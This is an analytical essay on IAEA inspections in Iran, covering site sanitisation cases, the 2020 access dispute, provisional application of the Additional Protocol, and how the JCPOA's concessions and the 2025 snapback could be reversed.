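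- Technicians melt several lumps together in a vacuum furnace and cast them. Thin films of uranium on the inside of the furnace burn and flake off as very fine particles, and the pump oil picks up uranium too.
- Machinists cut the casting to shape, turning perhaps 20% or more of the metal into chips, many of which burn in air.
- Since the metal is so valuable, other staff dissolve the scrap in acid and purify it for reuse. Each step also requires samples for testing, which contaminate more instruments.

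The workers then need showers and a laundry, and the waste water runs into a sewer or septic tank, where inspectors can take more samples. A state would also rehearse the whole process many times with natural or depleted uranium, possibly for years, before risking enriched uranium. Kelley's example was Al Atheer, where Iraq had nearly finished a building of about 5,000 square metres for this work when inspectors identified it in 1991.

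Kelley dismissed as amateurs those who thought such a site was easy to clean, but Heinonen was no amateur. On uranium metal, though, Kelley's argument was much stronger, and Heinonen himself had told Reuters in 2013 that complete sanitisation was "very difficult to achieve" once someone had used nuclear material. But Al Atheer also partly weakens Kelley's case. Iraq had not yet brought in any uranium, so inspectors recognised the plant from its layout and ventilation, and swipe samples would not have helped. Before the first uranium arrives, the evidence consists of equipment, which a state can remove.

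R. Scott Kemp of MIT made a different objection in an email to Truthout. He wrote that a state already making bomb parts is only days from a weapon, so finding the workshop then would be too late to matter. This makes Heinonen's example a poor test of the 24-day limit, but it doesn't justify the limit, since 24 days would be far too slow in that situation. The rehearsals Kelley described would give inspectors an earlier chance if someone told them where to look.

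Neither Kelley, Kemp nor Truthout answered the point about research without nuclear material. Heinonen said that some Iranian clean-ups in 2003 had "left no traces" while discussing work that used no uranium, but Truthout treated this as a claim about uranium work.

### What inspectors found at six sites

The IAEA had already dealt with clean-ups at three Iranian sites before this argument, and it visited three more in 2019 and 2020.

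| Site | Request for access | Delay before access or sampling | What changed at the site | What sampling found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | 2003 | Several months | New floor, fresh paint on the walls | Enriched uranium in a ventilation duct |
| Lavisan-Shian | 2004, after Iran had cleared the site | Access came in June 2004 | No buildings left, soil scraped away | No nuclear material |
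| Parchin | 2012 | More than three years, to September 2015 | Five nearby buildings gone, ground paved, main building renovated | Two particles of man-made natural uranium |
| Turquzabad | Not public; Israel called for a visit in September 2018 | About five months from Israel's call, to February 2019 | Containers gone, ground scraped | Natural, low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium |
| Varamin | January 2020, after questions in August 2019 | Seven months, to August 2020 | Most buildings gone since 2004 | Man-made uranium |
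| Marivan | January 2020, after questions in August 2019 | At least seven months | Support buildings razed from 2019, a bunker later | Man-made uranium, including depleted uranium |

Kalaye Electric was a workshop where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges and enriched a little uranium. Iran replaced the floor and painted the walls but left an old ventilation duct in place, and swipe samples from the duct revealed the secret work. Truthout reasonably cited this case to argue against Heinonen, since Iran had far longer than 24 days to clean the site and still failed to remove the evidence. Albright thought the embarrassment had taught Iran to be more thorough.

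Iran was much more thorough at Lavisan-Shian. The site had housed the Physics Research Center, which Albright linked to a military nuclear programme. In late 2003 and early 2004 Iran demolished everything there and carted away the rubble and earth. Albright's institute published satellite images of the work, and the IAEA used them to ask for a visit. Albright told the Senate that inspectors found no evidence of nuclear material. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) went further in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, writing that the clean-up had made environmental sampling impossible. Iran refused to let inspectors examine the rubble. It explained the demolition, then and since, by saying that Tehran's municipality had taken the land for an expressway.

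The IAEA later concluded from other information that someone had worked with uranium at Lavisan-Shian. In a January 2022 letter, which the IAEA (2022) described to its Board, the agency told Iran that in 2003 someone at the site had drilled into at least one of ten natural uranium metal discs, weighing about 10 kg in total, to make flakes. Someone had then treated the flakes chemically at least twice. The site is therefore the best evidence that a state can remove all traces of uranium, or at least enough that inspectors cannot find any. But Iran needed months, had to destroy the whole site and could not hide the demolition from satellites.

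Parchin is a military complex about 30 km southeast of Tehran, where the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a weapon in one building. Albright argued that Iran cleaned and rebuilt the main buildings because it couldn't credibly demolish them while inspectors were asking to see them. FDD (2016), a memo from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes the demolition of five other buildings and signs of paving and landscaping around the site.

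Iranian technicians took the samples themselves when sampling finally happened in September 2015. *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site* (MacMillan and Sturdee, 2015) reported Iran's statement that IAEA inspectors were not present. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, insisted that the procedure protected the samples' authenticity. According to the Juneau Empire's *UN agency*, he also told reporters that he had entered the building and seen signs of "recent renovation work". The Arms Control Association defended the arrangement on the grounds that the IAEA supervised it, and FDD explains that inspectors watched remotely. Remote supervision might catch a faked swipe sample, but an inspector in the room can decide on the spot to swipe a different duct.

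The samples contained two particles of chemically processed natural uranium, but no trace of the explosive chemicals that Iran said it had stored in the building. Solomon (2016) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the Obama administration had concluded the particles were probably connected to Iran's past weapons programme. Uranium had apparently survived three years of renovation, but two particles were too few to establish what Iran had done there.

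At Turquzabad, an open-air storage site in Tehran, the traces survived but the containers did not stay. In a speech in September 2018, Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, called on the IAEA to go there immediately. Israel Hayom (2019) recalled his claim that the site had held 15 kg of radioactive material, since removed. From early November, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report of that February, satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground. (The IAEA gives most of its reports and resolutions on the subject this title, so their dates are the easiest way to tell them apart.)

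Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found several kinds of uranium. Some low-enriched particles contained uranium-236. The IAEA (2021) noted that the isotopically altered particles resembled ones found earlier in Iran on imported centrifuge parts. It sent Iran these further results in September 2020, 19 months after the visit. The agency concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. It judged that in 2018 Iran had dismantled some of the containers at the site and moved others intact to an unknown place. Iran denies moving any containers intact and says a tenant changed the ground while tidying up for the landlord.

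Varamin is the strongest evidence for Moniz's argument. The IAEA believes that Iran ran a small plant there until 2003, milling uranium ore and converting it into other compounds. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004. Swipe samples taken sixteen years later, in August 2020, still contained processed uranium consistent with conversion work. Iran maintains that the site was used to extract sodium sulphate.

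Iran began clearing Marivan, an explosives test area with a separate group of support buildings, before the IAEA first wrote to it about the site in August 2019. Satellite images had shown signs of sanitisation from early July. Iran may have guessed which sites would come next after the IAEA sent it a letter about Lavisan-Shian on 5 July, or it may have been acting on the publicity about Turquzabad. A deadline that starts with a formal request gives no protection against a state that starts clearing earlier. When inspectors arrived in 2020, they could not enter a control bunker, and Iran later demolished it, according to Albright and colleagues.

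The cases support Moniz's view that uranium persists, since sampling found it at five of the six sites after delays much longer than 24 days. They are weaker evidence of how often Iran cleaned a site without being caught, because a site that Iran cleaned perfectly and that no foreign government suspected would not be on the list. They also don't test Albright's scenario of a small, sealed centrifuge plant whose removal was planned in advance. Turquzabad shows that inspectors can prove uranium was present without knowing where it went.

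Sampling revealed little about the explosives work. The IAEA based its conclusions about the tests at Marivan largely on photographs and documents, many of which Iran said had come from Israel. Heinonen's warning still applies to that kind of research.

### The refusal of January 2020

The dispute over Varamin and Marivan is the best record of how Iran resisted a request for access while the JCPOA was in force. In July and August 2019, the IAEA sent Iran three letters, each about a different place and with supporting information. It gave coordinates for Varamin and Marivan. Iran didn't reply. The agency then sent three reminders, handing over the last on 17 January 2020.

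On 26 and 27 January 2020 the IAEA notified Iran that inspectors would come to take samples on 28 and 30 January. According to the IAEA's report to its Board of 3 March 2020, Iran said on 27 January that it was "unable", the word used in the Additional Protocol, to provide access to either place. Iran did not offer the IAEA another way to settle its questions, although the Protocol required it to try.

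In a letter the next day, Iran relied on the JCPOA to say that it would "not recognize any allegation on past activities". *Environmental Sampling in Iran* (Rauf, 2016) recounts that on the day the deal was concluded, Iran and the IAEA had agreed a "road-map" for clearing up questions about Iran's past. Paragraph 14 of the JCPOA dealt with those questions, and the Board closed its consideration of them in December 2015.

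The agency replied on 31 January that its questions arose from the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol and had nothing to do with monitoring the JCPOA. This was a strong answer because the Board had not released Iran from its duty to declare uranium, even though it had stopped discussing whether Iran once worked on a weapon. In 2020, Iran still had to declare any uranium that remained in the country from 2003.

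Rafael Grossi, by then head of the IAEA, met his Iranian counterpart, Ali Akbar Salehi, in Vienna on 11 February 2020. IAEA and Iranian officials met again in Tehran on 29 April and 16 May. On 21 May the agency sent more evidence, including public sources and information that Iran had provided in 2003. Iran answered on 2 June that it was willing to cooperate but that "legal ambiguities" remained. It said nobody should describe its position on "such non-urgent issue" as a denial. The IAEA replied that there were no ambiguities, and in his report of 5 June Grossi told the Board that Iran had denied access for over four months.

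Three days later, the Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note On the Report of the IAEA Director General* (2020) set out Iran's objections. Iran complained that the IAEA had shown it only "copies of papers", which it called fabrications by intelligence services. It argued that a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, meaning Israel, could not use Iran's agreements against it, because a treaty gives no rights to outsiders. It also feared an endless process of answering thousands of pages of allegations one by one. Finally, it pointed out that it already gave extensive access, having hosted 432 of the 466 inspections carried out in 2019 in countries whose nuclear programmes the IAEA had not yet fully cleared.

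The argument about outsiders is weak, because Israel only supplied information, and agreements Iran had signed gave the IAEA the right to ask questions. The Protocol's negotiators had also deliberately let the agency use all the information it had. Iran's worry about forgery deserved to be taken more seriously, since a hostile intelligence service has reason to invent evidence. But the IAEA had asked to take samples, which is one of the few ways to check such evidence independently.

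The Board's resolution of 19 June 2020 called on Iran to give "prompt access" to the two places. Two months later, on 26 August, Iran and the IAEA announced a settlement during a visit by Grossi to Tehran. In their joint statement (IAEA, 2020), Iran agreed to give access "voluntarily" on dates the two sides had already set. The IAEA stated that, based on the information it then had, it had no further questions and no further requests to visit undeclared places.

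The word "voluntarily" let Iran avoid admitting that it had always been obliged to open the sites. The IAEA conceded little at the time with its own statement, because it covered only the information then available. Grossi said in a statement to the IAEA Board in early 2021 that inspectors had visited the sites and that both sets of samples contained man-made uranium. Iran had kept the inspectors out for seven months but had not removed the traces.

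The joint statement doesn't explain why Iran gave way. The Board's resolution had increased the pressure, and in the same month the United States tried to bring back UN sanctions. Iran may also have decided that places it had cleared years before, or had just finished clearing, were safe to open to inspectors.

### Why the IAEA used the Additional Protocol

There is no public evidence that anyone ever started the 24-day procedure, and the record is fairly clear that nobody did for the disputed sites. The IAEA described its visits to Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan as complementary access under the Protocol, and in its January 2020 letter it expressly separated the requests from the JCPOA. The Joint Commission worked confidentially, so it could have handled a request about another site that never became public.

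The IAEA gave only a legal reason, which was that the safeguards agreement and the Protocol already covered its questions about undeclared nuclear material. On its face, Section Q of the JCPOA could have covered them too, because it allowed visits to check for undeclared material. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Reach Agreement*, the suspected activities dated from before 2003 and were not continuing. Investigating them as possible breaches of a 2015 deal would have been awkward.

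There were other reasons to request access under the Protocol rather than the JCPOA, though the IAEA did not mention them. The Protocol allowed inspectors to request entry at 24 hours' notice. Iran's defence rested on a paragraph of the JCPOA, and a request under the JCPOA would have let Iran argue about that paragraph in the Joint Commission for three weeks. The request would probably have failed to win enough votes there too, because the Europeans would have needed the support of Russia or China.

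If the IAEA had made a written request under Section Q on 26 January 2020, Iran's deadline would have been 19 February, more than six months before it actually opened the sites. But if the members had not reached five votes, the procedure would have ended without any advice for Iran to follow, and Iran could have presented that as a ruling in its favour. The request under the Protocol had no deadline, but no group of governments could vote it down.

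### From the samples to a finding of non-compliance

After the sampling, the dispute shifted from access to explanations, as the IAEA wanted to know where the uranium had come from and where it was now. Levelling Lavisan-Shian had not concealed the work there, but it helped end the inquiry. In January 2022 the IAEA gave up and told Iran that the matter was "no longer outstanding", because Iran had provided little information, the site was gone and too much time had passed.

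In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium at Marivan, and the IAEA closed that question too, without changing its view of what Iran had done there. The questions about Varamin and Turquzabad stayed open. Iran said in June 2023 that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find where the particles came from. The Board passed resolutions in June and November of both 2022 and 2024, and in the last one it asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment.

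Meanwhile, inspectors had found a gap in Iran's uranium accounts. In 2022 they checked 302.7 kg of natural uranium as Iran dissolved it at a conversion plant. The material included solid waste from uranium conversion experiments done between 1995 and 2000 at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. The waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. When the IAEA recalculated the balance for the laboratory's uranium metal experiments, it found more uranium missing than measurement error could explain. Renovating the site could not have hidden this, because the evidence was in figures Iran had submitted some twenty years earlier. Iran said the IAEA's calculation was incorrect.

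The comprehensive assessment, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), appeared on 31 May 2025. Albright and colleagues, who analysed it site by site, say it was the first time the agency had connected all four places it had been investigating since 2019 and the missing laboratory uranium. The IAEA's conclusions were as follows:

- At Lavisan-Shian, Iran used some of the undeclared metal to make small neutron sources, devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. It built them into scaled-down implosion systems and set these off.
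- At Marivan, it carried out four explosive tests in 2003 with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. It also planned a "cold test", a trial of a complete device with natural or depleted uranium in place of weapons-grade material. The agency didn't know whether that test ever took place.
- At Varamin, workers sorted the equipment by contamination in 2003 and 2004 and packed it into 13 containers. Iran considered five of them "essential".
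- At Turquzabad, Iran stored material or contaminated equipment from this programme between 2009 and 2018. The agency does not know where it is now.

The IAEA described Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan as parts of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s. Albright and colleagues thought this too mild because they believed some weapons work continued after 2003 in a smaller, better hidden form. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* cautioned that the findings, though serious, do not reveal whether Iran intends to build a weapon. That seems right, since even the newest particles proved only where old material had been, and Iran's decision to keep the equipment for years could have several explanations.

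Iran denied sanitising any of the sites in its reply, *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* (Permanent Mission of Iran, 2025). It blamed scrap-metal scavengers for the demolition at Marivan and said that only one building had changed at Varamin. It attributed the uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad to sabotage and said that its security services had recently found further clues. Sampling can't rule out sabotage, because a planted particle looks the same as any other. But a saboteur would have had to plant several different types of uranium at Turquzabad, and Iran had not produced evidence that satisfied the IAEA.

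On 12 June 2025 the Board passed a resolution finding Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It based the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities at several places. The failures it listed included sanitising sites and giving inaccurate explanations. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had kept all its nuclear material out of weapons.

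Nearly six years had passed since the first letter. Even then, the Board put off deciding when to send the UN Security Council the formal report that such a finding requires. It also declared its support for the talks under way between Iran and the United States, the day before Israel attacked Iran.

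## How the deal made concessions reversible on both sides

Inspectors entered Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan under the Additional Protocol, which Iran had signed but never ratified and could stop applying by sending a letter. Iran's negotiating partners could also reverse their concessions. The United States lifted most of its nuclear-related sanctions through presidential waivers, and a single government could bring back the UN's sanctions.

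### Applying a treaty before ratifying it

States usually sign a treaty first and ratify it later, often after a vote in parliament. Under provisional application, a state carries out the treaty in the meantime. Article 17(b) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998) allows a state to "declare that it will apply this Protocol provisionally" at any date before the Protocol enters into force. The article has no rule on how a state stops applying the Protocol provisionally.

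Under general treaty law, set out in Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, provisional application ends once a state tells the others that it does not intend to become a party. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* adds that a state applying a treaty provisionally by its own unilateral act may stop at any time. Article 25 refers only to states, while Iran's Protocol is with an international organisation. But the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, extends much the same rules to such organisations.

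According to the Commission, provisional application is legally binding while it lasts. The state must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot excuse a breach by citing its own laws. But it can end provisional application by giving notice, and the Commission sets no minimum notice period. Iran's parliament ordered the 2021 halt in a law of December 2020, but that law would not have excused Iran for turning inspectors away while the Protocol still applied. The government avoided this problem by giving notice first, in a letter dated 15 February 2021 that took effect on 23 February.

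Iran said only that it would stop applying the Protocol, not that it no longer intended to join. This wording probably doesn't create a legal problem for Iran, because the Commission's guide allows a state to rely on other grounds if it notifies its partners. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board that June, doesn't raise the issue. It describes the halt as contrary to resolutions of the Security Council and the Board, but doesn't call it a breach of the Protocol itself.

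These rules apply only unless the parties agree otherwise. The JCPOA's negotiators could have required six months' notice, but they didn't. Under paragraph 64 of Annex I, Iran would notify the IAEA of provisional application and "subsequently seek ratification", consistent with the roles of its president and parliament. Iran's negotiators could promise to ask parliament for a vote but could not guarantee ratification.

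### The precedent of 2003 to 2006

Iran had already applied the Protocol once and stopped. In September 2003 the IAEA's Board gave it until the end of October to declare all its enrichment material and admit inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023*, Iran agreed with European foreign ministers on 21 October to suspend enrichment and ratify an additional protocol. The Board then held off reporting Iran to the Security Council. According to the IAEA's *Iran Signs Additional Protocol on Nuclear Safeguards*, Iran said when it signed the Protocol on 18 December that it was already acting in accordance with it.

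The bargain began to fail in August 2005, when Iran resumed uranium conversion under its new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. In September the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement but delayed the report to the Security Council. It asked Iran to ratify the Protocol promptly and to keep applying it until then, according to the IAEA (2006). The Congressional Research Service points out that Iran had no international legal obligation to do either. In January 2006 Iran announced that it would restart centrifuge research at Natanz, and on 4 February the Board reported Iran to the Security Council.

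Iran answered in a letter dated the next day, quoted in Dawn's *Tehran asks IAEA to remove cameras*. It told the IAEA that its commitments would now rest only on the safeguards agreement, and it classed the Protocol among "non-legally binding measures". In the same letter, Iran told the agency to remove its additional surveillance equipment by mid-February, according to The Irish Times' *Iran to end IAEA inspections by mid-February*. Ahmadinejad's order, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Ahmadinejad*, suspended the Protocol from 5 February.

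Lawyers can dispute whether this first period counted as provisional application. The IAEA wrote in 2026 that Iran had "provisionally implemented" the Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, but SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, lists provisional application only from 16 January 2016 to 22 February 2021. In a letter published by the Acronym Institute, Iran said it had applied the Protocol voluntarily during the first period and cooperated "beyond its obligations". In the JCPOA, Iran agreed to apply the Protocol provisionally under Article 17(b), so the second commitment was legally firmer while it lasted, though almost as easy to end.

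In September 2008 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported that without the access it had lost, the agency could make no progress in checking that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. By then the Security Council had imposed sanctions and made its own demands about the Protocol, with little effect.

The negotiators of 2015 knew that Iran had stopped applying the Protocol within a day of being referred to the Security Council, just when other governments most wanted inspectors to have wide access. They accepted provisional application again, but this time set a date for replacing it with a firmer commitment.

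### The exchange planned for October 2023

Transition Day was set for eight years after the JCPOA came into effect on 18 October 2015, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. Under Annex V, Iran would then seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, the United States would seek legislation to end the sanctions that its presidents had until then only waived, and the EU would lift most of its remaining sanctions. If Iran had ratified the Protocol and Congress had passed the legislation, Iran could no longer have dropped the Protocol by sending a letter, and no president could have restored the old American sanctions by letting a waiver lapse.

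The deal required both governments only to "seek" the change. If Congress had voted down a repeal bill, or Iran's parliament had rejected the Protocol, neither government would clearly have broken the deal.

By October 2023 neither side had much left to exchange. The United States had left the JCPOA five years earlier, and Iran had stopped applying the Protocol in 2021. *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*, from the United States Institute of Peace, lists a step that each government "was supposed" or "was required" to take that month. *A Necessary Transition to Sanctions Convergence* (Caves and Lincy, 2023) called the deal a "dead letter".

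The Europeans kept their sanctions too. In a statement published by the UK government, they said Iran had twice refused chances to return to the deal and held more than 18 times the enriched uranium the deal allowed. They argued that the JCPOA permitted their decision, and they offered to reverse it if Iran complied. The Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement* also cites Iran's non-compliance.

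The Arms Control Association reported in *UN Missile Sanctions on Iran Expire* that UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme still expired on schedule. They were due to lapse automatically, whereas the steps that required a new decision by a government or parliament did not happen.

### Modified Code 3.1, which Iran also stopped

On the same day in 2021, Iran stopped applying both the Protocol and modified Code 3.1, which requires it to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Unlike the Protocol, the code belonged to the safeguards agreement, which was already in force, and Article 39 of that agreement lets Iran change such arrangements only with the IAEA's agreement. Iran also promised in paragraph 65 of the JCPOA's Annex I to apply the code for as long as the safeguards agreement remained in force.

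The IAEA therefore considers the code a legal obligation that Iran cannot suspend alone, and has repeatedly told Iran this. In its June 2026 report, the agency says that Iran's failure to apply the code is contrary to the safeguards agreement, but it does not say the same about the Protocol.

Since 2007, Iran has maintained that it may return to the older 180-day rule. In 2021 it stopped applying the code, along with the other measures it regarded as voluntary. It has cited paragraph 36 of the JCPOA, which in some circumstances lets a participant stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The deal's wording gives this argument some support, because it describes Iran's nuclear measures as "voluntary" and places the code in the same paragraph as the Protocol, under the heading of transparency and confidence building.

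The IAEA has the better case. Iran accepted the code twelve years before the JCPOA, and its obligation was to the agency, which was not a party to that deal, so a dispute with the United States over sanctions could hardly cancel it. But the agency has struggled to enforce its position. In March 2009, its legal adviser hesitated to call Iran's conduct a breach of the safeguards agreement. ElBaradei was firmer that November, when he reported that Iran's failure to declare the Fordow plant in time was "inconsistent with" its safeguards obligations. The Board also criticised Iran, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Board has never formally found Iran in non-compliance over these episodes.

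Meanwhile, Iran gained a good deal of secrecy. Citing its 2007 decision, it kept inspectors from checking the design of the Arak reactor until August 2009. In 2022 it told the IAEA that it had no plan to build a nuclear facility in the near future. In November 2023 an Iranian vice-president announced that excavation for a new reactor would start within days, but the IAEA still had no design information. On 12 June 2025 Iran announced an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when Israel attacked, and a year later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

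### Sanctions relief and the American exit

Some of the other governments gave up their sanctions more firmly than others. The UN Security Council ended its earlier resolutions but kept a way to restore them. The EU repealed most of its economic sanctions. The US president revoked several executive orders and waived sanctions that Congress had written into law. Congress did not have to repeal those laws, and they stayed on the books.

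The American sanctions mattered most because they targeted companies outside the United States. A European bank or an Asian oil buyer that dealt with Iran could lose access to American finance. If the United States restored these sanctions, many foreign firms would leave Iran even if their own governments wanted them to stay.

In paragraph 26 of the deal, the US administration promised not to reintroduce the sanctions, "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". Iran stated in the same paragraph that it would treat their return as grounds to stop performing its commitments, in whole or in part.

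On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would stop participating in the JCPOA and restore the sanctions, noting that the two sides had failed to reach a new agreement. The JCPOA had no withdrawal clause, so the United States did not have to give notice. It stopped attending meetings the next day. The US Treasury gave companies 90 or 180 days, depending on the sector, to wind down their business with Iran, and the last of the waived sanctions returned in November 2018.

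Iran was complying at the time, and the UN, the EU, the IAEA and the other participating governments continued to report this until July 2019. Iran first took its complaint to the JCPOA's dispute process and asked the remaining participants to make up for the lost trade. On 8 May 2019, a year after Trump's announcement, President Hassan Rouhani cited paragraph 26 as grounds for cutting back on Iran's commitments. In July Iran exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level.

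Other governments disagreed about whether the deal allowed this. The E3 said in November 2020 that they did not accept Iran's argument, but the US government agreed that Iran could stop performing its commitments once American sanctions had returned. Paragraph 26 only records what Iran had said it would do, so it doesn't settle the matter on its own. Paragraph 36 is clearer, because it lets a complaining participant stop performing after the dispute process has failed. Iran claimed in January 2020 that it had exhausted that process.

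### Why no veto could stop snapback

The Security Council normally needs a new resolution to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto one. Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran indefinitely. Under Resolution 2231, the Council would instead vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted, so a veto would bring them back. Some accounts of the talks credit the idea partly to Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister.

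The process begins when a participant state notifies the UN Security Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". The Council must then vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council adopts nothing within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT. Any permanent member can therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, and no member can use a veto to stop them from returning.

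A single participant could start this process, so after 2018 France alone could have restored every UN sanction, even though the E3 and the EU together could no longer win a vote on access to a suspected site. If the complaining state told the Security Council within the 30 days that Iran had resolved the problem, the sanctions stayed lifted. But Iran had warned that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, so using the procedure would probably end the deal.

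The United States was the first to try to restore UN sanctions under the deal's rules, in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. The Security Council's president, an Indonesian diplomat, replied that the American notification had "no legal effect". On 19 September, Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, declared the sanctions restored anyway. The UN secretary-general took no action because most of the Council disagreed with the American claim. The Biden administration withdrew it on 18 February 2021, three days after Iran wrote to the IAEA that it would stop applying the Protocol.

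### How the E3 used it in 2025

The snapback option was due to expire on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 would end. Since snapback took 30 days, the E3 had to start it by about mid-September. They had referred Iran's breaches to the deal's dispute process in January 2020, and from December 2024 they repeatedly warned the Security Council that they might use snapback. They started it by notifying the Council on 28 August 2025.

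On 19 September the Council failed to adopt the resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. A week later it rejected the Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline to April 2026. Neither draft came near the nine votes a resolution needs, so nobody had to use a veto. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

In a joint letter on 18 October, China, Iran and Russia argued that the E3 had lost the right to complain because they had stopped meeting their own commitments, that the E3 had not exhausted the dispute process, and that the Council's business with Iran's nuclear programme had ended. The Media Line's *Iran Tells UN Its Nuclear Restrictions Under Resolution 2231 Have Expired* quotes a letter from Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, saying that the resolution and all the earlier sanctions had lapsed. Nuclear Engineering International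 reported that, according to Iran's Foreign Ministry, only the Non-Proliferation Treaty now bound the country.

The first objection refers at least partly to the sanctions that the Europeans kept after October 2023. It is weaker than the similar argument against the United States in 2020, because the United States had announced its departure from the deal, while the E3 had stayed in it and justified keeping the sanctions under the deal's terms.

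The complaint about the dispute process is stronger. The JCPOA requires a complaining state to describe its efforts to exhaust that process, and the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that any government took action under the process after January 2020. The E3 say they tried in good faith for years to resolve the dispute, both inside and outside the process. But the E3 have the stronger argument at the Security Council, because Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, and notification alone triggers the vote.

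The claim about the expiry date depends on the other two because, under the resolution, the planned end of all UN measures would not take effect if the old sanctions had already returned.

Russia and China could not veto the revived sanctions, but they reject them and are unlikely to enforce them with much effort. The IAEA's Board treats the revived resolutions as binding. In November 2025 it told Iran to comply with them and to apply the Protocol, which Iran had always considered voluntary. Iran responded the same day by ending its September agreement on restarting inspections, and blamed the E3's use of snapback.

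### How long each concession took to undo

Some of Iran's concessions were physical. It moved surplus centrifuges, and the pipework and electrical equipment needed to run them, into a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. It sent enriched uranium abroad in return for natural uranium. At Arak it was building a heavy-water reactor whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. Iran removed the reactor's core vessel, or calandria, and filled the vessel's openings with concrete.

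The table lists these alongside the legal concessions, ordered from quickest to slowest to undo. The times for centrifuges and the Arak core are rough judgements, since Iran never simply reversed either step; the other times are based on what happened.

| Concession | What undoing it takes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | A letter to the IAEA | Immediate in 2006, 8 days in 2021 |
| Cameras and other extra monitoring equipment | A request that the IAEA remove them | About 10 days allowed in 2006, less than a month in 2022 |
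| UN sanctions relief | One participant's notification to the Security Council | 30 days, after the dispute process |
| US sanctions relief | A presidential decision | Announced in a day, complete after 180 days |
| Stored centrifuges | Reinstalling the machines, pipework and electrical equipment | Probably months |
| Exported uranium | Enriching a new stock | About 14 months from passing the limit to holding ten times as much |
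| Arak reactor core | Building and installing a new vessel | Probably years |

Breakout time measures the combined effect of the centrifuge and uranium limits. In 2015 the Obama administration estimated it at two to three months. The administration expected the deal to lengthen it to at least a year, and judged that it had done so when the limits took effect in January 2016. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that it had fallen to about 12 days. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, put it at one or two weeks.

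Iran's nuclear program had gone well past where it stood before the deal. Iran had installed more advanced centrifuges and learned to enrich uranium to 60%. Just before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including about 441 kg enriched to 60%. The JCPOA had limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, so Iran held nearly 49 times the permitted amount. The UN sanctions that returned in 2025, by contrast, were the ones the Security Council had written between 2006 and 2010.

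Iran's most durable concession was removing the core of the Arak reactor. The IAEA still listed the reactor as under construction in June 2025, more than nine years later. But Iran had prepared for the deal to fail. Ali Akbar Salehi, then its nuclear chief, said on Iranian television in January 2019 that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for the core, or calandria, before filling the original ones.

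### Whether reversibility helped or hurt

Reversible concessions probably made the deal possible. In 2015 President Obama faced a hostile majority in Congress, and Iran's parliament had not ratified the Protocol in more than eleven years. Waivers and provisional application let both governments act without asking their legislatures to make lasting changes. Both sides promised only to "seek" those changes in 2023, which suggests that neither expected an easy vote even then.

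The arrangement also produced results for a time. Iran kept to the limits for about three and a half years, including more than a year after the United States left. It kept applying the Protocol for 33 months after the American exit, long enough for inspectors to take the samples at Varamin and Marivan. Because Iran could cut back gradually, it did not have to choose between accepting the loss of sanctions relief and leaving the deal altogether, and its officials kept saying that they would return to full compliance.

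This kind of leverage works only if the other side responds with a concession. Trump restored American sanctions but got no new agreement. Iran exceeded one limit after another but did not recover its oil trade. After the E3 restored UN sanctions, inspectors did not regain access to the sites bombed in June. Each government had carried out a threat that might have been more useful if held back, and then had less to offer.

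Monitoring was among the quickest concessions to withdraw, which made this worse. Iran could cut it to gain leverage in any dispute, including one about banking. But the physical concessions, which took longer to reverse, depended on monitoring. A one-year breakout time gives useful warning only if someone notices when the year begins. While the IAEA watched the storage hall at Natanz, it would have seen crews removing centrifuges. Once Iran could end that monitoring with eight days' notice, other governments could no longer count on having most of a year to react.

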